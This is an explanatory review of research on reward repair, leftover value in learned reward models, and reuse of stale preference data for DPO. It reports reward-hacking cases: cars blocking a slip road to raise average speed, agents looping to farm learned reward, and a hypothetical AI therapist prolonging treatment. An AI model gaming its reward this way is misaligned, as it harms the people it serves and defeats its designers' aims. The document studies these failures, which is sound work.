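Designers may not need to learn the whole reward from comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed hand-written reward and learn a correction g:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and the teacher compares its attempts with those of a reference policy, such as an older policy. The method then updates the correction g to fit the teacher's answers. Suppose the written reward gives attempt A a total of 8 and attempt B a total of 5, but the teacher prefers B. The correction could raise B's total or lower A's. The method penalises changes to the preferred attempt's total, so the correction tends to lower A's. When the written reward ranks a pair correctly, the method penalises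 changes to either total. These penalties weaken over the rounds, in case the written reward is wrong in other ways.

The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small gardening task. The written traffic reward favoured high average speed, which led automated cars to block a slip road to stop other vehicles joining the motorway. With simulated preferences and three runs per method, the repaired rewards matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, by the end of training.

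Without the penalties, the corrected reward gave too much credit to poor actions by the older reference policy. This is the usual problem with judging whole attempts, and a relabeled buffer would be exposed to it too.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran relearning tests in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations. New policies trained on the repaired rewards reached nearly the best possible performance in all three. Training them longer than the policies trained during repair improved results in the pandemic simulation and did no harm in traffic, but performance eventually fell in the insulin simulation. The researchers recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair method used.

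Unlike QPA, the method pairs each attempt by the current policy with one by an older or simpler policy. When the researchers replaced half of these pairs with pairs of current attempts, early performance fell in the pandemic and gardening tasks, and later performance fell in the insulin task. The mixture eventually did better in the pandemic task. Pairing current behaviour with old behaviour may therefore avoid some of the waste that Hu and colleagues found when they drew clips from the whole buffer.

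The method could be useful for rescoring old records, because the written reward already gives a rough score to behaviour that nobody has compared. But the correction is a neural network, and the penalties cover only the compared attempts, so the correction could be large on other old steps. The experiments trained policies with PPO on fresh experience, so they did not test how well a repaired reward would score a replay buffer.

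## Can relabeling write old instrumental value back into the reward?

Relabeling can reward an outdated means if the reward model has learned to score the means itself. In the key-and-lamp example, the key's value existed only in the critic, and it disappeared once the algorithm replayed the corrected rewards. If the rescored buffer instead gives 2 points to every step that picks up the key, further training preserves the old value rather than removing it.

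A reward model could learn to assign reward to the key for either of two reasons. The key may always have been present when the agent succeeded, so the model treats it as part of the success. Or people may have preferred clips of the agent fetching the key because they expected this to lead to success, and the model learned to assign reward to fetching it.

### Features that accompany success

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined what reward models rely on. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent earned a reward of 1 for standing on a goal block, which appeared in one of two corners. The researchers fitted a reward model to the true rewards of an expert's steps, which is easier than learning from comparisons. The agent hides the block when standing on it, and the model had learned to predict a reward whenever no block was visible. When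 the researchers erased the block from the image, the model predicted a reward close to 1. When they added a second block and put the agent on one of them, leaving the other visible, it predicted about 0.

In the video game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout, where the display changes one step after the reward, the model tracked the ball instead.

A means to success can mislead a model in the same way as a sign of success, such as a missing block or a changing score. If the agent holds the key in every record of taking the treasure, the records don't show which of the two earned the reward. When people later mark the treasure as worthless, the model can fit their answers by lowering its score for the treasure, the key or both.

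The wrong features did less harm than one might expect. Michaud and colleagues trained new policies on the learned reward in a grid with two goal blocks. The reward model's predictions were badly off there, but the policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward. In Seaquest without the score display, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the scores were 712 and 1,746, so hiding the feature the model relied on most did not widen the gap. They warn that the grid-world model would fail if the agent could reach an object that deletes the goal blocks, but they did not test this, and they kept the same objective throughout their experiments.

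### Comparisons that look ahead

The Bradley–Terry model, as most systems use it, assumes people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a case where this seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so it has the lower sum, but most people would probably prefer it.

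Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how much worse the agent's choices were than the best ones available:

regret = Σ (V(s) − Q(s, a)) = −Σ A(s, a)

Here V and Q are the values under the best possible policy, not the agent's own estimates. The quantity A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the optimal advantage. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

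P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(1) − regret(2)))

The researchers collected people's choices between clips from a grid world. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, and rewards learned under the regret model produced policies that served people's aims better. The model assumes that people can recognise a good decision when they see one, and this assumption is less likely to hold in a field they don't know well.

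### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted "reward" is an estimate of the advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

Using an exact advantage function as the reward leaves the best policies the same as under the true reward. Every step scores 0 or less, so no policy can total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by taking a best action every time. This holds for any discount factor. Learning is also faster, because each action's score already shows whether it is the best choice. In 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with an estimated advantage function than with the true reward.

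Estimation errors can do harm when a series of steps leads the agent back to where it started. Suppose the model scores one step at +0.10 and the step back at −0.05. Each loop gains 0.05, so without discounting the agent can do best by circling forever and never finishing its task. If every loop loses points, the agent will look for a way to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, and adding 0.1 to every score could change a loop's total from negative to positive.

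The researchers compared two ways of using the estimated advantage in 1,080 runs across 90 grid worlds. One policy took the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, and the other treated the estimated advantages as rewards to accumulate. The two policies performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers' hypothesis correctly predicted which policy would do better, based on the most rewarding loop and whether the best policy ends the episode. In the other two, the difference was small.

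One remedy is to add records of the agent staying in the end state and receiving no reward. Including these records in the comparisons moved the score of the best action in each state closer to 0, but not all the way there. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is not ruinous on average, but warn that it often adds an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging an episode.

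They also point out that the usual fine-tuning of chat models treats each response as a separate choice, so scores never accumulate around a loop. The system only has to favour the highest-scoring response, which is the right way to use an advantage. But the scores still depend on what people wanted when they made the comparisons.

### The key and the lamp after the change

Changing one reward can alter the advantage of much earlier steps. In the hypothetical example below, the treasure was worth 10 and is now worth 0, the lamp is worth 4, and γ is 0.9. Once the agent has fetched the key or entered the lamp room, it has only one way to continue.

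| Step | Old reward | New reward | Old advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Open door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take treasure | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head for lamp room | 0 | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Take lamp | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The old advantage of heading for the lamp room was 3.6 − 8.1 = −4.5. Only the treasure's reward has changed, but the advantage of taking the treasure stays at 0 because the agent has no better action in the treasure room. The advantages of the two opening moves change instead.

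Suppose the reward model has learned the old advantages exactly, and all the new comparisons show final steps, with the agent taking either the treasure or the lamp. If people judge by regret, neither step is a bad choice, so the comparison is a tie. The model already predicts a tie, so it doesn't change. Rescoring the buffer then gives the key path a return of 0 and the lamp path −4.5, just as before.

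If people judge only by what each final step yields, they will choose the lamp. Suppose the model learns the true difference and scores the lamp at 4 and the treasure at 0. The opening moves keep their old scores, so the lamp path has a return of −4.5 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.9, which is still lower than the key path's 0. The comparisons determine only the difference of 4, so the model could instead score the treasure at −4 and the lamp at 0, but the key path would still have the higher return, at −3.24 versus −4.5.

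The agent would therefore keep fetching a useless key, even though the new comparisons were accurate and every stored score came from the latest model. Asking a person to compare the two opening moves would expose the problem, because the old model predicts only a 1% chance that they will prefer heading for the lamp room.

A neural network might also lower the key's score by generalising from the final steps. The example assumes that it doesn't, so it shows only that the fault is possible.

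### When the leftover cancels out

Designers often reward progress on purpose, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to wait for the final result. Leftover value in a reward model might work the same way and do no lasting harm.

There is a theorem that supports this argument. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra reward never changes the best policy if it has the form

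F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. In tasks that end, the potential of the end state has to be 0. The agent gets credit for reaching a promising state and loses the credit when it moves on. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel and only −Φ(starting state) remains. Every policy pays that amount, so their ranking stays the same.

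To apply this to the example, let Φ be the old value of each state: 8.1 at the start, 9 with the key, 10 in the treasure room and 4 in the lamp room. Add the leftover F to the correct new rewards:

| Step | New reward | Leftover F | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| Open door | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Take treasure | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Head for lamp room | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 8.1 = −4.5 | −4.5 |
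| Take lamp | 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 |

The key path has a return of 0.81 × (−10) = −8.1, and the lamp path has a return of −4.5. The lamp path's return is higher by 3.6, the same margin as with no leftover.

The opening moves have the same scores here as in the failed update, so the difference comes from the final steps. The old value cancels out only if the treasure scores 10 less than the lamp, but people who judged the final steps by what they yield scored it only 4 lower. Their answers corrected the treasure's reward but did not remove the credit the model had already assigned to approaching it.

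Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q values include the potential. Old instrumental value left in the reward is therefore no worse, if it has this form, than old values in the critic, which further training can correct. But in both cases, if the buffer has lost the step between the choice at the start and the treasure, the −10 for the treasure can't reach that choice.

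### Rewards the agent can collect repeatedly

A fixed bonus for taking the key does not have the form of a potential difference. Suppose all the new rewards are correct, except that the reward model still adds a bonus b each time the agent takes the key. If the agent can take it only once, b must exceed 3.6, the value of the lamp path, to mislead the agent. If the agent can put the key down and take it again, it can collect the bonus every second step, for a total of

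b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b/0.19

This exceeds 3.6 once b is greater than about 0.68. With γ at 0.99, the lamp path is worth 3.96, and a repeatable bonus of 0.08 is enough to exceed that. These figures are also illustrations.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the theorem by noting that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop should add up to zero. Potential-based shaping ensures this because the agent loses as much by putting the key down as it gained by picking it up. By the theorem's converse, an extra reward that lacks this form will change the best policy in at least some environments, though not necessarily in all of them, as the one-time bonus below 3.6 shows.

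In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that a reward model can cause the worst possible behaviour even if it mixes only a little value into the reward. They also describe a well-known failure from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its goal and ended up circling it.

Their example has three states. In a waiting state, each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability. Success takes the agent to a doorstep, where the reward is −1 per step. From there the agent can go on to a large prize, after which it returns to the waiting state. If the prize gives a reward of 100 and attempts succeed 1% of the time, an agent that always tries to move on averages 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward model scores the doorstep at 5 because it leads to the prize. Under that score, staying on the doorstep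 earns 5 per step, while going for the prize earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays on the doorstep, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation as the weight β in

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

apart from a change of scale or zero point. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough to keep the agent on the doorstep. For any fixed degree of conflation, the result holds if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, but the researchers expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't revisit the most rewarding states often but can easily stay in, or return to, a promising state that earns little.

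In their example, the end still earns its full reward, so the reward for the means has to compete with it. After a change of objective, the old end may earn no reward. In that case, for the agent to pursue the means, the leftover reward for it only has to exceed what the agent could earn by doing something else.

### Value in place of advantage

The doorstep result is consistent with an exact advantage function being harmless, because the two learned rewards are different. An advantage compares an action with the best alternative in the same state, so staying on the doorstep gets a negative score. Marklund and colleagues consider a reward that depends only on the agent's current state, so it cannot subtract the value of the previous state. They prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state and take future rewards into account, the fitted reward equals the value function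 plus a constant. With longer clips, it becomes a mixture of reward and value.

A reward model's inputs therefore matter. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the reward model saw the screen but not the agent's action. Marklund and colleagues report that in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They attribute this to a learned reward for promising positions. The agent could keep collecting that reward on the ladder, but completing the level would have ended the game.

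The human annotators contributed to such problems. Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge only the outcomes visible in each clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences produced what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour, rather than encouraging exploration. Human feedback led to clearly worse results than simulated feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, although labeling errors also contributed in Montezuma's Revenge. Human feedback led to better results in Beamrider, probably because the annotators' hints about progress helped.

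Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practice resisting a compulsion, for a minute at first and then for longer. If the reward model learns to reward short periods of resistance for their own sake, the therapist can earn more reward by repeating them than by curing the patient, because a cured patient stops treatment. The developers could fix this fault once they noticed it, but the model might also reward other intermediate steps.

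### Learning the goal and the anticipation separately

A reward model could avoid storing anticipation as reward if it had somewhere else to put it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, fit two functions to people's comparisons, a reward r and a value V. They score a clip by

r(first step) + … + r(last step) + V(final state)

V stands for what people expect to happen after the clip ends, and those expectations can be wrong. The researchers simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One mistakenly believed the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both.

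A model of this kind that had learned the original key-and-lamp task accurately would have given fetching the key and heading for the lamp room a reward of 0 each, with the anticipated value of the treasure captured in V. After the change, new comparisons of final steps would only need to lower the treasure's reward from 10 to 0. Rescoring the buffer with r alone would then give the key path a return of 0 and the lamp path a return of 3.6.

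The separation requires a lot of data. In an experiment with simulated people, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons between three-state clips with different end states to reduce the typical error to 0.1, where the goal's reward was 1. Learning took longer when the simulated people's choices depended more on what they expected to happen next. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the expected future was then identical and cancelled out. The experiment used a separate table entry for every state, so it does not show how well the method would work with a neural network.

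Choosing pairs of clips that end in the same state could help with relabeling even if the reward model has no separate value function, because people would have less reason to prefer one clip for where it leads. But such pairs may be rare in a buffer, and they cannot show how people weigh different end states.

### A test of whether old means survive

A direct test would change the agent's objective, rescore its stored experience with an updated reward model, and measure how often the agent still pursues the means to its old objective. The experiments described so far cover parts of this test. Wan and colleagues changed the reward, but their agents did not learn it from comparisons. McKinney and colleagues trained new policies on learned rewards but kept the objective the same.

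The experiment could use the key-and-lamp task, with an added stone that the agent can pick up but that is never useful. A simulated teacher would first compare clips under the old objective until the agent reliably took the treasure. The researchers would then set the treasure's reward to 0, collect a fixed number of new comparisons, update the reward model and rescore the whole buffer. Training would continue on the buffer alone, so that new experience could not correct the labels.

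Four versions of the second stage would separate the possible causes:

| | Keep the old critic and policy | Train a new critic and policy |
|---|---|---|
| **True new rewards** | Shows how long old values and habits last | Shows what the data and algorithm produce by themselves |
| **Rewards from the updated model** | Shows the combined effect | Shows the effect of the learned reward |

The most informative comparison is between the two new policies. If the one trained on learned rewards fetches the key more often than the one trained on true rewards, neither an old critic nor old habits can explain the difference. Comparing the key with the stone would show whether the reward model overrates the key in particular or picking things up in general. With the old critic and true rewards, the policy should fetch the key less often as training continues. If it does, but the behaviour persists with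 learned rewards, the reward model is probably sustaining it.

The researchers should vary where the new comparisons come from. The worked example predicts that comparing only final steps will not fix the problem, but that adding comparisons of opening moves will. They should also test a key that the agent can take only once against one it can put down and take again, since a much smaller leftover reward should be enough to cause the problem when the key can be retaken. The teacher could judge by summed reward in some runs and by regret in others. In some runs, the key should also open the lamp room, because an agent that stopped fetching it there would have lost a useful behavior.

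The rescored buffer would provide another check. The researchers could put the learned and true rewards on the same scale, subtract the true reward from the learned one at every step, and compare pairs of stored paths with the same length, starting state and final state. If the difference comes from a potential, its discounted sum is the same for both paths, so it can't change which is better. If the sums differ and the path through the key has the larger one, the reward model still favours the old means in a way that potential-based shaping can't explain.

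## Is old preference data still useful after a language model has changed?

Old preference data can still improve a language model that has changed, as long as the stored responses are better or more varied than the ones the model writes now. Once the model's own responses surpass the stored ones, training on fresh responses usually helps more, even if the old ones are relabeled.

The stored experience of a language model is usually a set of prompts, each with two responses and a label showing which one a person or another model chose. Preference fine-tuning trains a model on these comparisons, normally after supervised fine-tuning has trained it to imitate example responses.

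### Two ways to learn from comparisons

In the older approach, the model writes several responses to each prompt and people compare them. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then has the language model write new responses and trains it on the reward model's scores. Because the reward model makes mistakes, the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage:

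maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the model being trained, π_ref the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. Offline learning methods use a similar penalty to stay close to their data.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, trains on the stored pairs without a separate reward model and without writing new responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. The best policy under the objective above is

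π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π\* gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

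m = β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

loss = −ln σ(m)

Each ratio divides the probability of a response under the model being trained by its probability under the reference model. The first term of the margin m is positive if the preferred response has become more likely, and the second subtracts the same quantity for the rejected response. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) converts the margin into the predicted probability of the label, and the loss is large when that probability is low. With a smaller β, the ratios must change more to produce the same margin.

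Suppose β is 0.1. At the start of training the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2) ≈ 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the preferred response instead became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely.

Both stored responses can therefore become less likely under DPO, while the model shifts towards responses that nobody has compared. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) discuss this weakness of learning from pairs in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*. They also point out that both responses in a pair may be worse than what the model already writes. DPO still tries to raise the probability of the better response relative to the other.

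### Stale responses and stale labels

Old preference data can be stale in two ways, either of which can happen without the other. The stored response may be one the current model would no longer write, or the label may reflect an earlier standard.

Suppose an assistant writes short computer programs. Its early versions often wrote programs that did not run, and reviewers at the time preferred long explanations. The current version's programs run, but some of them delete files without asking, and the developers now want short explanations. These are the four possible combinations:

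| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Old responses** | Can teach the model to write programs that run, but also favour long explanations | Can teach short explanations, but include no programs that delete files |
| **New responses** | Include programs that delete files, but still favour long explanations | Can teach short explanations and discourage deleting files, but cost the most to produce |

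An old reward model scores new responses based on the old preference data it was trained on. That data may not have included any programs that delete files, for example, so the model's score for one would be an extrapolation.

Relabeling old responses cannot correct errors that appear only in new ones. The errors it can correct may also be rare by now. If broken programs have fallen from 40% of the assistant's answers to 1%, learning to avoid them can directly improve only 1% of its answers, although it may also help the assistant avoid other kinds of mistakes.

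With DPO, a new label changes a training example only if it reverses the preference. Suppose a new reward model rescores 60,000 stored pairs, and its preferences match the old labels on 90% of them. Relabeling would change 6,000 training examples.

The model may also retain the old preference, and even when every stored label is right, the choice of reference model affects how much of that preference training removes. Suppose earlier training gave a long explanation a margin of 2 over a short one, and a new label reverses the preference. If the developers keep the original reference model, m starts at −2 and the loss at 2.13. At a margin of +2, the model would favour the short explanation as strongly as it used to favour the long one. If they use the current model as the new reference, m starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69, and a margin of +2 only restores the original balance between the two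 responses.

### When a model's own responses go stale

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measures what happens when a model learns from responses it wrote before its most recent updates. Each update used 64 responses, but the researchers varied how many the model wrote at a time. If it wrote 64, every update used new responses. If it wrote 256, it made four updates before writing more, so the last update used responses written three updates earlier.

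Fresh responses helped most when good responses were unlikely under the starting model. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, and PPO shortened the model's responses faster with fresher data. In another, the reward favoured responses of average length, which the starting model often wrote, and freshness made little difference. Two simpler algorithms showed the same pattern, although some runs with the freshest data were unstable.

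Staler responses also lowered performance on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions, where the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters. In all the language model tasks, a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons scored the responses, so fresh responses helped even without new comparisons.

Using each response for several updates did less harm than using stale responses. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each response as with one, probably because it excludes responses whose probability has changed too much. Another method, which trains the model to imitate the best of several responses, did better with two updates than with one, but too much reuse made it worse.

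The stale responses in these experiments were only a few updates old. Later studies mostly compare a model's own responses with stored responses from other models. They show when stored data are useful, but they don't isolate the effect of age.

### Have the stored responses been overtaken?

Sun and colleagues compared training a model on stored responses with training it on fresh responses of its own. The stored responses came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts with responses from many different models. PairRM, a model that judges which of two responses is better, labeled both sets, so the stored responses had new labels from the same source as the fresh ones.

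Each model went through up to two rounds of DPO. The table shows its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with reference answers. The win rates are corrected for length because GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour longer answers.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
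| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 always gained more from fresh responses. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did best with stored responses first and fresh ones second. Phi-2 always did better with stored responses, but its win rate barely changed, so its results are weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues conclude that preference fine-tuning has an early stage, when varied data help most, and a later stage, when quality matters more.

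They also propose a test for choosing between the two sources. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two fresh responses with each of two stored ones. If the fresh responses win more than half of all the comparisons, the developers should train on fresh responses. Before the first round of DPO, the fresh responses won 62% of the time for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. After Zephyr had trained on stored responses, its fresh responses won 66% of the time.

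This test correctly identified the better source in eight of the nine cases in the table. It failed for the Zephyr model that had already trained on fresh responses. That model's new responses won 58% of the comparisons, but it then gained more from stored ones. With a correction for length, the new responses won only 46%, so part of their apparent lead may have come from their length. The test also pointed to stored responses in all six cases for two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and these did work better, although Pythia's win rates stayed below 3%.

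Matrenok and colleagues likewise found that the better source of responses depended on the quality of the stored ones. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, using four algorithms, including DPO. Some runs used stored responses, and others replaced them with responses from the starting model. In the Magpie-Air dataset, the stored responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was stronger than the models in training, and most algorithms performed best with them. In UltraFeedback, the stored responses were weaker than the starting models' own, and most algorithms performed best with regenerated responses.

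Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses tested their quality more directly. It raised one model's AlpacaEval win rate from 18.1% to 23.0% with Magpie-Air, but lowered it to 9.8% with UltraFeedback. The DPO comparison is less clean because the stored UltraFeedback pairs kept their original GPT-4 labels, while a reward model labeled the regenerated pairs. Still, UltraFeedback helped Zephyr a great deal but was a poor source of training data for these stronger models. A preference set can lose its value because the model has improved, even if the standard for judging responses stays the same.

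### Variety and distance

Better responses do not always make better training data. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that were better but less varied than those in UltraFeedback. In the first round, these responses raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did, while UltraFeedback raised it by 12.7. After Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, another round of UltraFeedback added only 3.0 points, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6, and Zephyr's own responses added 12.5.

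At least for this model, variety mattered more than quality at first, but quality became more important later. The result is also consistent with the coverage problems of other offline learners. Labels on widely varied stored responses can teach the model about qualities that its own attempts don't reveal because they are too similar to each other.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found that an outside model can help even when it is the only source of stored responses. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models they were training, to write five responses to each prompt. A reward model scored the responses, and the highest and lowest became a preference pair. These pairs worked much better than pairs built from the model's own responses for a version of Mistral-7B that had little training beyond supervised fine-tuning. They worked worse than the models'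 own responses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had been trained more thoroughly beforehand.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution shift. They measure how close a response is to what the model would write with

w = exp((1/T) Σ ln(p_t / Σ_v p_t(v)²))

The response has T tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives the token at position t a probability of p_t, and each possible token v a probability of p_t(v). The sum in the denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. If the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.54, so the most likely word has a ratio of 1.30 and the least likely has a ratio of 0.19. The weight w is the geometric mean of these ratios over the whole response.

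The model's own responses usually have a w above 0.9, while responses from other models usually have a w below 0.6. Developers could use w to sort an old preference set by how far the current model has moved from each response. They would need to check the quality of each response separately, because a low w does not show that a response is bad.

How far the model can move also depends on the KL penalty. A weak penalty lets it move further towards responses it would rarely have written. When Matrenok and colleagues trained a Llama model on Magpie-Air with their own algorithm, regenerated responses worked better under a strong penalty (β = 0.1), but stored responses from the stronger model under a weak penalty (β = 0.003) gave the best results overall. They warn that a weak penalty suits narrow tasks but may be unstable in larger training programmes covering many abilities.

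Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) argue in *CROCO* that the usefulness of preference data depends on whether the responses come from the model being trained. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO in seven languages, using either its own responses or those of a smaller model, aya-3B. The model wrote 64 responses to each prompt. They used the response with the highest reward as the preferred one, and the response whose reward was closest to two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one. When they trained on all the languages together, the model's own responses worked better in five of the seven.

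On a set of benchmarks for each language, the average gain was slightly larger with the model's own responses (0.4 points) than with aya-3B's (0.2). In Danish, aya-3B's responses gave the larger gain, 1.7 points compared with 1.1. Its responses may have helped less on average because they were worse, since aya-3B started with lower scores than EuroLLM-9B in every language. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the responses' origin from that of their quality.

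Zhang and colleagues also tried generating fresh responses throughout training, for Danish only. This worked slightly worse than using a fixed set written by EuroLLM-9B at the start. The fixed set raised the score by about 0.6 points, while the runs with fresh responses stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The researchers suggest that the model exploited the reward model's biases when it could keep adapting to them. But the runs with fresh responses used only 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, so the comparison is weak evidence against using fresh responses.

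### Different tasks and mixed data

The best source of responses may also depend on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained models with DPO on stored responses from other models, on the starting model's own responses, or on a mixture. The same reward model labeled all the responses, and each method used the same number of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.7 points higher on mathematics prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding when trained on its own responses than when trained on stored ones. It scored 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations.

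Differences in length did not explain these results. Li and Khashabi suggest that stored responses add variety, which could matter more when a prompt has many good answers. A mathematics or coding problem usually has a checkable answer, so comparing the model's own successes and mistakes may be more useful. But each of the four categories contains only some of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so gaps of about three points may be due to chance.

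The mixture drew responses from the two sources with equal probability. It gave the highest AlpacaEval win rate for both models and both datasets:

| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Stored | Own | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
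| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The gains were smaller on eight other benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and following instructions, where mixing raised the average score by at most about a point over the better single source. Still, Li and Khashabi give a good reason to keep some old responses when adding new ones, especially since the model then has to write only about half as many.

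InCo-DPO combines the two sources within a single response. A stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens, and the model in training writes the rest. Wang and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.81 between the reward for the first 100 tokens of a response and the reward for the whole response, so a better opening should lead to a better response, while most of the text still comes from the current model. InCo-DPO also makes the model choose its words less randomly, which keeps the responses closer to what it would normally write. Training on these responses worked better than training on responses from either model alone.

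Developers could adapt this method to an old preference set by keeping the opening of a good stored response and having the current model finish it. Any errors in the new ending would be the current model's own, so a new label could help correct them. But Wang and colleagues used openings from a stronger model, and openings from an older, weaker one might not help.

### Rescoring or regenerating on the same budget

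None of these experiments compares rescoring and regeneration using the same amount of computation. Li and Khashabi matched the number of training pairs, but generating the fresh responses took extra computation. Matrenok and colleagues generated six responses per prompt to replace the stored ones. A fair test would have to compare many rescored pairs with a smaller number of fresh ones.

Suppose scoring a response with a reward model takes 1 unit of computation and writing a response takes 10. Rescoring a stored pair then takes 2 units, while writing and scoring a fresh pair takes 22. The computation needed to rescore 60,000 stored pairs would produce only about 5,500 fresh ones. Fresh pairs would have to be about 11 times as useful on average to justify the extra computation, not counting the computation used for training.

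If people supply the labels instead, and each comparison costs the equivalent of 500 units, an old pair costs 500 units and a fresh pair costs 520. That is only 4% more, so developers have little reason to pay people to compare old responses unless those responses are better or more varied.

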